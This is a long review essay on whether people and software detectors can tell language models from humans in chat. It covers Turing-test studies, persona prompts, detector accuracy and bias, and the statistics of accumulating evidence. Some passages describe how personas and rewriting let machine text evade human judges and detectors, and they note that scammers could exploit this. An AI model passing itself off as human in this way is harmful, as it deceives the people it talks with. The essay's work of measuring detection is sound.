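The older experiments suggest that careful interrogators who had a real human for comparison could usually pick out the language models of 2023 and 2024, at least with the prompts the researchers used. It's much less clear that the length of the conversation was the reason.

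Nobody appears to have repeated any of the four experiments on a newer model. Temtsin and colleagues revised their paper in August 2026 but still report only the GPT-4-Turbo games. They think their result may hold for other language models too, and that progress is now incremental enough that such a test may not be worth repeating for several more model generations. This looks wrong, because in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, for example, interrogators correctly identified GPT-5 with a persona prompt only 41% of the time.

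The closest thing to a newer version of the New Zealand experiment comes from Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 judges question GPT-5.2 and a human side by side, in Finnish, with no time limit. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers had predicted that the judges would do better than chance, partly because models are trained on much less Finnish text than English. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

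This is a serious problem for the view that removing the time limit is enough. It isn't a clean repeat, though, because the setup was harder on the judges in several ways. They had to answer another player's questions as well as ask their own, and a typical judge asked only five, so the games had few turns even though they lasted a long time. Both answers appeared at the same moment, which removed timing as a clue. The prompt also told the model to match the length of the human's answer, which would have hidden the wordiness that developed in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Prizes were awarded by raffle, so the judges had no financial reason to be right.

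Segersven and Henttonen also recorded judges' reasons for each verdict, which allows a rough check on whether coherence and a stable self expose a machine. They asked for a verdict after every question, 178 in all, and scored each type of reason from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). Judges based only 9 verdicts on how an answer fitted with earlier ones. These scored −0.11, but there were too few to draw a conclusion. The 73 verdicts based on signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and routines, scored 0.14. Looking for a self therefore helped a little, but not enough to bring the final verdicts above chance.

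The persona may have made contradictions less useful as evidence of a machine. GPT-5.2 had written its own prompt, which allowed it to forget details, shift its opinions slightly and give evasive answers, as people do.

Friends may be better placed than strangers to notice when a persona is inconsistent, because they have years of earlier conversations to compare with. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language model that imitated one of the researchers using ten years of his messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the man and the model for up to ten minutes and picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. This isn't distinguishable from guessing, but with so few rounds the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The paper also cites a separate study in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from a particular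 person. The imitations failed with these acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

Wellyanto and colleagues gave the players a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. They did this partly to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would have made the game trivial. Outside the game, a friend with doubts could ask such a question.

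## The case that people can no longer tell, even with more time

The opposing view is that people can no longer pick out a language model in a text conversation, even with more time. There is good evidence that they can't, at least in short chats between strangers. The evidence that more time doesn't help is thinner, and much of it comes from one experiment in which Jones and Bergen tripled the length of their test.

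### The five-minute tests

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds against others from the same group, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both chats on a split screen and could send one message of up to 300 characters at a time.

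Jones and Bergen mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They chose these two models and the persona prompt because they had done best in earlier trials of seven models and five prompts. They also tested both models with a bare prompt, which told them they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator they were human. Both prompts included the same kind of background information, such as the rules of the game, recent news and, for the games with students, the psychology courses on offer. The persona prompt also specified a character and a writing style.

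ELIZA and GPT-4o, the latter with only the bare prompt, served as a check that the interrogators weren't clicking at random.

When the models used the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games and Llama in 56%. With the bare prompt, these pass rates were 36% and 38%. ELIZA passed in 23% of its games and GPT-4o in 21%, so the interrogators were not simply guessing.

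These rates are fairly precise because there were many games. GPT-4.5's true rate could be from about 67% to 78%, and Llama's from about 50% to 62%, though these ranges treat every game as independent and each interrogator played several. The precision matters for Llama because a small experiment that found no difference would be weak evidence that people can't tell. Here the data make it unlikely that interrogators as a whole could recognise Llama more than half the time.

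The table gives the pass rates for each group, along with those from the later 15-minute test.

| Witness | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, bare prompt | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1, bare prompt | 26% | 47% | not tested |
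| GPT-4o, bare prompt | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

### Three times as long

Jones and Bergen ran the 15-minute test to answer the objection that five minutes is too short. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games, each lasting the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 passed in 59% of its games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

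The 73% and 59% rates belong to different models, so the fall from one to the other does not show an effect of the extra time. Llama, the only language model in both tests, had a rate of 56% each time, so tripling the time appears to have made no difference.

But the five-minute figure for Llama combines students and Prolific workers, and no students took part in the longer test. Among Prolific workers alone, Llama's pass rate fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance. For Llama, the data are consistent with anything from a 20-point fall to a 2-point rise. Still, two similar drops suggest that the interrogators in the longer test were slightly better at spotting the machine. The extra time may not be the reason, since they were different people, played fewer games each and couldn't stop early.

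Even if the extra time helped, it only raised people's accuracy from below chance to about chance. Prolific workers correctly chose the human over Llama in 35% of the five-minute games and 44% of the 15-minute ones. Given the number of games, their true accuracy in the longer test was probably no higher than about 52% against Llama and 49% against GPT-5. Fifteen minutes was not enough for these interrogators to recognise these models with this prompt, and I think this is the strongest evidence for the view that people can no longer tell.

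Comparisons within each test aren't much more helpful. In the five-minute games, interrogators who talked to Llama for longer were more often right, while those who talked to ELIZA for longer were more often wrong. Those interrogators could stop whenever they felt sure, so the pattern is hard to interpret. In the 15-minute games, accuracy didn't depend on how many messages the players exchanged.

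People may also leave extra time unused. In a pilot of their game about imitating a particular person, Wellyanto and colleagues allowed 20 minutes per round, but interrogators consistently decided within ten. Someone who decides early benefits from a longer conversation only if they keep testing their first impression.

### Readers and longer threads

In the experiment by Rathi and colleagues, the students each read 50 transcripts and did worse than the interrogators who had asked the questions. The students judged the most convincing GPT-4 witness to be human 78% of the time, and real humans only 58% of the time. The interrogators had split almost evenly on the same GPT-4 conversations, because the researchers had chosen the transcripts to give that split.

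The readers improved as they went along, even though nobody told them whether they were right. Many said they first checked for formal writing and later came to suspect slang that seemed overdone. This is a small sign that practice helps, and Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether people can learn to detect models with feedback.

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) set the length of each conversation themselves, so early stopping couldn't distort the results as it may have with the students' transcripts. They took real Reddit discussions and had a language model rewrite every comment, keeping the order of replies and the approximate number of words. Participants saw the real and artificial threads side by side, cut off after 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments, and had to pick the real one.

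The 203 people who passed the attention checks were right 61% of the time overall, 66% when GPT-4o had written the artificial thread and 56% when a smaller Llama model had. Bouleimen and colleagues had predicted that longer threads would be easier, but they found no significant effect of length (p = 0.36; chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about a third of the time). Only eight-comment threads differed clearly from one-comment threads, and one such difference in five comparisons could well be luck. At 16 comments, accuracy was close to guessing again, perhaps because people lost focus.

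This is useful evidence that more text doesn't automatically help a reader, but it is less relevant to a long conversation with one partner. A new copy of the model wrote each comment, with no persona, so no character had to stay consistent across comments. Readers also couldn't ask questions.

The experiment also gives little evidence that some readers are especially good at detecting AI. Fifty-eight participants got at least 80% of their answers right, and Bouleimen and colleagues studied their explanations, considering them the most reliable. But each person judged only about six pairs, so about 50 people would have scored that well even if everyone had the same 61% chance of being right on each pair.

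### How much depends on the prompt

The persona prompt, which people wrote, doubled GPT-4.5's overall pass rate. With the bare prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA. One could therefore object that the interrogators were fooled as much by a skilled prompt writer as by a machine. In UC San Diego's announcement, Bergen similarly suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

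Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. This seems right for detection, since a scammer can also write or copy a persona prompt, and knowing that a person wrote it doesn't help the victim.

The objection is also somewhat weaker now. In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to GPT-5.2 in a few sentences and asked it to suggest a prompt. It produced a page of advice, which included hesitating slightly and not using lists, constantly offering friendly validation or understanding everything too quickly. The researchers added only the instruction about answer length. So a newer model could write most of its own instructions for seeming human, although people still had to ask for them.

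A persona doesn't make every model convincing, however. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people into three-minute group chats with language models, with four participants in each chat. Afterwards everyone had to say which of the others were human. The models had personality prompts but were small (roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters). They sent about 3.5 times as many messages as the humans did, and their messages were more than three times as long.

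Di Maio and colleagues report that the people were 72% accurate, which cuts against the view that people can no longer tell. But half of the participants whom they labelled human were machines, and they missed about a third of the real humans. If the 72% refers to individual participants, these figures imply that only about 28% of them were human. Somebody who labelled everyone a machine would then also have been 72% accurate. The people still did better than guessing, since they would have labelled 66% of the humans as human and only about 25% of the machines. (Di Maio and colleagues say that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans and no machines, which would make 12.5% the chance level, but this is hard to square with so many wrong labels.)

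The view also applies only to text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time.

### Judges with something in common

UC San Diego's announcement describes the students as slightly better than the Prolific workers at detecting the AI, possibly because they shared a campus and could ask each other about it. The difference was small for GPT-4.5 with the persona, but Llama with the persona passed in 65% of its games with Prolific workers and 45% of those with students, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

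Shared knowledge may not fully explain why the students did better than the Prolific workers. The students asked more questions about logic and maths, and they were more accurate with almost every strategy that both groups used. They may have been more careful, or more familiar with how young people write online. The 15-minute test did not include the students. Their results against Llama in five minutes are compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 64%, so they might have been able to detect it reliably in a longer test.

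Specialist knowledge may help judges detect an AI more than a shared campus does. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In Finland, a shared language and culture didn't help. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but it usually came from the model.

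The game run by Wellyanto and colleagues gives only weak support for the idea that knowing the person is the greatest advantage. Interrogators compared the model with the real man, and also with friends who were imitating him. In the comparison with friends, they took the model for the real man in 7 of 10 rounds. Ten rounds are too few to show that the model was the better impersonator, but there is no sign that it was much worse.

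### Longer tests and newer models

Fifteen minutes is still a short conversation. In Jones and Bergen's longer test, an interrogator typically sent only about 11 messages to each witness. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that tests lasting an hour or more might be more demanding, and would better show how well a model could keep up a long deception.

No published Turing test appears to have had people question a recent model continuously for an hour or more. The Finnish games come closest, but each judge asked very few questions. There were also only 36 judges, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%, and Finnish judges might still have a moderate ability to recognise the model. The WhatsApp study lasted a week, but its volunteers didn't know they had anything to detect.

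A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor may eventually produce such a test. Kurzweil wagered that a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029. Mantic's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* reproduces the rules, which require three judges to interview the computer and three humans for two hours each. Each judge would spend eight times as long with the machine as in Jones and Bergen's longer test, and would have three people to compare it with.

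Newer models seem to be getting harder for people to recognise. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) used the same task with GPT-4 and GPT-5, in two sets of experiments with more than 3,800 participants in total. Participants read short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings, each followed by one answer from a person and one from the model. When the task was to pick the human answer, the scores correspond to more than 70% correct against GPT-4 and less than 60% against GPT-5. People did better when the task was to pick the machine's answer, but they still did worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.

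They remained better than chance in both tasks. People who often used chatbots were better at picking out GPT-5's answers, whereas Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from such experience. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) covered six tasks, including conversation, with 1,916 human judges. The title suggests that the gap between humans and machines is narrowing, which is a weaker claim than saying it has closed.

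A suitable judge may still detect a model that people can't recognise. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), a language model picked the human conversation from pairs of dialogues 78% of the time. Llama's 56% after 15 minutes could mean either that no useful difference was left or that the interrogators overlooked or misread one.

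## The case that software can tell when people cannot

To test whether people miss signs of machine text, some researchers have given software the same transcripts that people judged. They concluded that machine text remains detectable and that people are poor judges of it. The evidence is strong for essays and articles but weaker for chat.

### How text detectors work

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so it can measure how predictable a text is. The simplest detectors run a passage through a model, average the logarithms of the words' probabilities, and classify it as machine-written if the average is high. This works because language models tend to generate high-probability words, but plenty of human writing is predictable too.

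Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, looked at what happens when the wording changes slightly. Their idea was that a model's own phrasing tends to sit at a local peak of probability, so nearly any small change makes it less likely. A change to a person's phrasing may make it either more or less likely. The test goes as follows:

1. A second model makes about 100 slightly different versions of the passage. For each one, it blanks out two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, then fills the gaps.
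2. The model suspected of writing the passage computes the log probability of the original and of each version.
3. The program subtracts the versions' average from the original's value and divides the result by the versions' standard deviation, which measures how much they vary.
4. If this score is above a threshold, the program labels the passage as the model's.

Suppose the original has a log probability of −200, and the versions average −215 with a standard deviation of 5. The score is 3, which suggests a machine wrote the text. If the versions averaged −201, the score would be only 0.2.

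On news articles written by five early models, DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.87 for the best previous method of this type. But it works best when the scoring model also wrote the text, and companies often keep their chatbots' probabilities private. A faster successor, *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), scores each word separately and so avoids DetectGPT's repeated rewriting of the text.

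Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples of text, as Botometer learned from labelled accounts. Developers typically collect human text from before 2022, have a language model rewrite each piece, and train a neural network to separate the originals from the rewrites. Pangram and GPTZero, two leading commercial detectors, are classifiers of this kind. Such classifiers can be extremely accurate on text that resembles their training data and much less accurate on other text. Mitchell and colleagues found that two early classifiers matched DetectGPT on English news, did worse on medical research and failed completely on German. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports a similar drop in accuracy on new topics or text from new models.

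An LLM judge needs no special training and can quote the phrases it relied on, but until recently LLM judges did badly. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models on the same 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who had written the wording 55% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2, from 2025, and 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026.

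### The same transcripts with software as the judge

*Inverse Turing Bench* consists of 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The LLM judges read both transcripts and were told to ignore the interrogator's side. GPTZero scored each witness's messages separately, and the researchers counted the witness with the higher "human" score as its choice.

GPTZero was right in 89.4% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 77.9% and GPT-5.5 in 75.9%. The interrogators who had held the conversations were right in 54.6% of the same pairs, even though they could ask anything they liked and the software only read the conversations afterwards. This is the best evidence that people were missing a real difference.

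Only some software can tell, though. GPT-4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than guessing. Neither did DetectGPT, which scored 46.3%, although the researchers ran it with a tiny scoring model that had written none of the transcripts.

The persona prompt lowered the LLM judges' accuracy much as it lowered people's. Opus was right on 95.8% of the pairs without a persona and 59.0% of those with one. GPT-5.5 fell from 93.4% to 57.6%, and the human interrogators from 68.5% to 39.9%. The overall scores therefore depend heavily on the share of witnesses with the persona, which was about half. A scammer would presumably always use a persona, and Opus did only slightly better than chance against witnesses that had one.

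GPTZero's accuracy stayed steady when the witness had a persona. It was right on only 59.0% of the 61 pairs with ELIZA, a result that guessing could easily produce. Opus and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time. Excluding the ELIZA pairs, GPTZero was right about 93% of the time.

*Inverse Turing Bench* explains this as a contrast between statistical and semantic detection, and classes GPTZero as a detector based on word probabilities. That label seems out of date. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF* (2025) also describes GPTZero as measuring how predictable a text is and how much its sentences vary, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it as a neural network trained on human and machine text. Either way, GPTZero detects wording typical of language models, so it can miss a crude program that isn't one. The LLM judges seem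 to rely more on whether the witness comes across as a person, which a good persona can fake.

However, all the persona witnesses played the same character. The prompt's rules were never to end a sentence with a full stop, never to use an apostrophe and usually to write fewer than five words. A classifier may easily spot a model that follows such rules too consistently, so GPTZero might do worse against a looser or more varied character.

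Detection accuracy did not rise consistently with dialogue length. Across groups of dialogues of different lengths, it ranged from 79% to 100% for GPTZero, 59% to 86% for Opus and 72% to 88% for GPT-5.5. The longest groups contained few examples, and the dialogues all came from five-minute games, so these results are weak evidence about conversations that last for hours.

### Imitating real users' replies

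Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, used a classifier instead of a human judge. They took real replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit, and had nine language models write a one-sentence reply to the same post in the style of the same user. They trained the classifier on equal numbers of human and machine replies and tested it on replies it hadn't seen. Accuracy near 50% would mean the imitation had succeeded.

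The models were open-weight, which means that anyone can download and modify them. Pagan and colleagues tried five set-ups, each adding something to the one before:

1. a plain request for a short reply
2. a description of the user's interests and manner
3. ten of the user's earlier replies as examples
4. earlier posts by the user that were relevant to the topic
5. further training on replies from the same platform.

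With only the description, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform. Adding examples lowered its accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant posts lowered it by a further 2 to 10. The description itself hardly helped the models avoid detection, and further training sometimes made their replies easier to detect. When the researchers had each model write 20 replies and used a separate program to pick the most human-looking one, the main classifier was still right 70–80% of the time. The remaining differences were largely in emotional tone and style.

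Making the replies sound more human also made them less similar in meaning to what the user had actually said. The researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared it with the list for the user's real reply. The table shows the median similarity, where identical replies would score 1.

| Reply used | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the description alone | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
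| Best set-up, most human-looking of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Best set-up, closest in meaning of 20 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The models could write replies that looked human or replies that matched the user's meaning, but seldom replies that did both. Choosing replies for how human they looked and choosing them for how well they matched the meaning led to the same reply only 5–10% of the time, and chance alone would give 5%. Pagan and colleagues see this as a basic conflict between sounding human and saying what a human would say.

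This matters less to someone chatting with a stranger, since they don't know what the stranger would otherwise have said, but it could matter a lot to a friend or spouse of the person being imitated. The low scores are hard to interpret as a failure, though, because people can answer a post in many reasonable ways, and the same user might not closely match their own reply on another day.

The 70–80% figure also favours the detector, because it had trained on replies by the same models on the same platforms. On the other hand, eight of the nine models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each reply was a single sentence. A classifier that does this well with one sentence might do better with a whole conversation.

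### One stranger instead of a pair

Someone who wonders whether a chat partner is an AI usually has only one conversation to judge, with no human conversation to compare it with. When GPTZero labeled each witness in *Inverse Turing Bench* separately, its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 77.4%.

Judging a pair is easier than judging a single witness because the detector only has to rank the two. It can give everyone who chats casually a high machine score and still be right, as long as the real machine scores higher. With a single witness, the detector needs a cut-off, and one that suits essays may be wrong for chat. If GPTZero's errors were split evenly between humans and machines, it would have flagged more than one human in five. At that rate, most of the witnesses it flags would be human wherever machines are rare.

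A better cut-off might recover some of the lost accuracy. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) report results for mathematical proofs that recent models had written to fit into real papers. Pangram 4 caught 32% of them with its own cut-off, and 66% with one chosen for this material so that it would flag only one human passage in a thousand. Choosing a cut-off for chat in the same way would require a large sample of conversations known to be human, from people who write like the suspect. A messaging platform might be able to collect one, but a person with doubts about a match on a dating app can't.

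### Short messages

Chat messages are also very short. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested three detectors based on word probabilities on passages of 10 to 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each length, they set the cut-off so that a detector would flag about 5% of human passages. The best detector, Binoculars, caught 59% of machine passages at 200 tokens but only about 11% at 10.

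A detector's cut-off can also fail on passages shorter than those it was set for. An average over a few words varies more than one over many, so the scores of short human passages are more spread out, and more of them cross a cut-off set for longer text. When Janga and Zhan applied Binoculars' 200-token cut-off to 10-token passages, it flagged 29% of the human ones. For the two other detectors, typical human scores also shifted with length. Applying their long-text cut-offs to short passages produced few false positives but missed almost all the machine-written text.

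Trained classifiers perform much better on short text. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two models imitate thousands of real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, in messages averaging 136 characters. On single messages, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.67, while a classifier trained on such data reached 0.97, and 0.92 on messages of under 50 characters.

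But the same classifier scored only 0.71 on individual tweets from fox8 and its matched human accounts, which were not in its training data. Averaging its scores across many messages from each account made up most of the difference. Shortness is therefore a serious obstacle when a detector has only one unfamiliar message, but a smaller one when it has suitable training data or more of the conversation.

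### Current models

*Inverse Turing Bench* used GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 as witnesses, all well behind today's models, and the best judges were newer than the witnesses. The judges may have learned to recognise these models' writing during training, and a 2026 model might be harder to detect.

Software seems able to detect machine-written text in ordinary documents. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram caught all 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and wrongly flagged none of 200 human ones. Desai and colleagues compared detectors on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human documents, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none.

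Current models from different companies write in recognisably different styles. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right company 98% of the time when shown stories, news articles and op-eds by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Text this distinctive can probably also be told from human writing.

However, detectors can fall behind when a new model comes out. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) report that after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram recognised only 34% of the scientific abstracts they had the model write, after being almost perfect on older models. Pangram's own test at the time found a detection rate of 99.5%, and Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in text length and prompts may explain the gap. An update in May greatly improved Pangram's performance. They also found that text rewritten to get past a particular detector usually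 did. A scammer with a new model may therefore have a couple of months' head start, and one who adapts to a known detector may have longer.

These results also come from documents, not conversations. The texts in the study by Desai and colleagues averaged 751 words, and most of the models that wrote them had no persona. No published test appears to have run a current detector on chat transcripts from a current model with a persona. The latest LLM judges may detect models with personas more reliably than Opus 4.6 did, since they are much better at judging documents, but this is a guess.

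### People who write with AI help

A detector estimates whether a person or a machine chose the words, but that may not match who is on the other end of the conversation. Someone who is shy or writing in a second language might ask a chatbot to polish their messages, but their partner is still talking to a person. A scammer might do the opposite and edit a machine's drafts by hand.

Current detectors do much worse on these mixtures than on pure cases. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the wording as AI's in 96.5% of fully machine-written documents, but in only 81% of documents where a model had written up or revised a person's ideas. In some of the latter, the model had barely changed the human's text, which makes the lower figure less surprising. On Chinese text, *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) found that one trained detector had an AUROC of 0.72 when a model had continued a human's text, but only 0.55 when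 the model had just filled scattered gaps.

Huang and colleagues had the opposite problem: even with an extremely strict cut-off, their detectors flagged as machine-written 17–42% of peer reviews that people had written and a model had polished. They then trained a version with a separate category for polished text. It rarely misclassified polished reviews as machine-written, but it labelled about half of the harder polished reviews as purely human.

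This makes it hard to enforce a rule that lets people polish documents with AI but not generate them. In chat, a flag on someone's messages doesn't prove that no human is involved. The WhatsApp volunteers could have seen the same flag if their partner were a nervous human who ran every message through a chatbot.

### Whom detectors wrongly flag

Detectors wrongly flag some writers more often than others. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts the best-known evidence, a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. After an AI revised the essays, the average fell to 11.6%. Non-native speakers often use more predictable wording, which detectors based on probabilities treat as a sign of machine writing.

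Schnell warns that this may not apply to current detectors, and the newer results suggest that the best ones have improved a lot. If just 2% of the 9,687 human documents in the study by Desai and colleagues were by non-native speakers, and detectors still flagged 61% of those, there would have been more than 100 false positives instead of one or none. But the documents were mostly long and formal, and many people use weaker detectors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared the scores 13 detectors gave 135,389 academic texts before and after professional English editing. The scores of seven detectors shifted enough to matter in practice, some up and some down, even though the author and content stayed the same.

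*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports anecdotal evidence that people and detectors also mistake autistic people's writing for AI's. Average error rates can hide such problems. In Janga and Zhan's tests, a single cut-off for 50-token passages flagged about 5% of human passages overall, but 13.2% of those from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news stories.

Human writing also changes over time. A classifier that Ren and colleagues trained on abstracts from 2010 correctly recognised 86% of human sentences from that year but only 73% of those from 2020. Today's detectors mostly learn from human text written before 2022, because nobody can be sure that later text is human. They may therefore increasingly mistake people for machines as people pick up new writing habits, including from chatbots.

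In response to the 2023 findings, the detection company Turnitin said its detector treated non-native speakers significantly differently only in texts below its suggested minimum of 300 words. Almost every chat message is shorter than that, so this defence applies to chat only if the detector reads many of a person's messages together.

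## Whether evidence adds up as a conversation grows

A detector that reads many messages together should do better than one that reads a single message, because weak clues can add up. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how far they add up. One group argued that year that detection must fail as language models improve, and another soon replied that even a tiny difference becomes detectable with enough text. The mathematics is correct in both arguments, so the disagreement is about which assumptions fit a conversation.

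### The limit on any judge

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two sources are, such as human and machine messages. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two sources give to each possible observation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of human messages and 15% of machine messages contain an emoji, and that a judge sees only whether a message contains one. The probabilities of an emoji differ by 0.05, and so do the probabilities of no emoji (0.90 and 0.85), so the TV is 0.05. TV ranges from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when no message could come from both.

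If humans and machines are equally common, the judge's best strategy for one message is to answer "machine" if it contains an emoji and "human" if it doesn't. This is wrong for 85% of machine messages and 10% of human ones, or 47.5% on average. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell derives a general formula for the smallest possible error, ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine messages. The remaining errors come from messages that either source could have written, so no algorithm can remove them.

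In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a similar limit for AUROC, which can't exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2. The table gives both limits for several values of TV.

| TV | Smallest possible error | Upper limit on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 47.5% | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.995 |

To catch 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of human ones, a detector needs the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text to be at least 0.89, out of a maximum of 1.

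Sadasivan and colleagues then assumed that more advanced models imitate human text more closely, so TV shrinks and even the best detector gets worse. They supported this with two small experiments, in which larger models had a smaller TV. In the first, they trained simple neural networks of different sizes on an artificial language with three-word texts, where they could calculate TV exactly. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text GPT-2 had learned from, sorting the model's vocabulary into five groups to make the probabilities easier to estimate.

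This is weak evidence about chatbots, because GPT-2 simply continues text, whereas a chatbot's further training can pull its style away from ordinary human writing. Desai and colleagues found that detectors still catch nearly all documents by 2026 models, so the gap between human and model writing doesn't close automatically as models become more capable. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) repeats the argument that any detector falls to chance as the distributions of human and model text converge, which is true but doesn't show that they will converge. The argument is stronger when somebody is trying to close the gap, for instance by using a persona prompt or training a model to mimic particular people.

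### What more messages can do

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, objected that a judge often has more than one text. Someone who suspects a Twitter account can read hundreds of its posts. The same limits apply, but TV is now measured between whole collections of posts, and it approaches 1 as the collections grow. In the emoji example, the best possible accuracy is 52.5% with one message, about 78% with 100 and about 93% with 375.

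Their main theorem gives the number of samples needed:

n = Ω((1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε)))

- n is the number of samples, such as messages, all from the same source and independent of each other.
- δ is the TV between human and machine for a single sample.
- ε is the AUROC the judge wants to reach.
- Ω means "at least some constant times".

According to the proof, about 2,100 messages are enough to reach an AUROC of 0.99 when δ = 0.05. But the proof wrongly assumes that a detector can always reach the upper limit on AUROC. In the emoji example, the best AUROC with one message is 0.525, not 0.549. Correcting for this raises the number of messages to about 3,700 but doesn't change how it depends on δ. That number covers the worst case, and the emoji example would need only about 470.

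Because δ is squared, the judge needs about four times as many messages when the difference between humans and machines is halved. Detection remains possible for any difference above zero, but it can require an impractically large number of messages.

Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the distributions move closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much a judge can learn from the gap that remains. He adds that although more text can't make the best possible judge worse, the judge's error needn't approach zero unless the new text keeps adding new differences.

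### A test that reads one message at a time

The best way to combine independent messages is a likelihood-ratio test, which updates the odds after each one. For the emoji example, it works like this:

1. Start with the odds that the partner is a machine. If a machine and a human are equally likely, these are 1 to 1.
2. When a message contains an emoji, multiply the odds by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5.
3. When a message has no emoji, multiply the odds by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.944.
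4. Stop and answer "machine" if the odds reach 99 to 1, or "human" if they fall to 1 to 99. Otherwise, read another message.

Natural logarithms make the test easier to follow because they turn the multiplications into additions. An emoji then adds 0.405 nats (a unit of evidence) to the score, and its absence subtracts 0.057. If the partner is a machine, the average message adds 0.15 × 0.405 − 0.85 × 0.057, or about 0.0122 nats. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to 4.595 nats, so the test needs roughly 375 messages.

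A judge who starts with a 1% suspicion has initial odds of 1 to 99. The score has to rise from −4.595 to 4.595, which takes about 750 messages. Two judges who start with different levels of suspicion could therefore read the same conversation correctly and still disagree for weeks.

Chance also affects how strong the evidence is. A machine would use about 56 emojis in 375 messages, give or take 7. If it used 49, the odds in favor of its being a machine would be only about 3 to 1, but if it used 63, they would be more than 2,000 to 1.

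In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, each witness sent about 11 messages, so 375 messages would take more than eight hours. If the machine's emoji rate were 12.5%, the test would need about 1,400 messages, and at 11% about 8,500. But a judge can use many clues at once. Ten unrelated traits, each as informative as the emojis, would cut the total from 375 to about 38.

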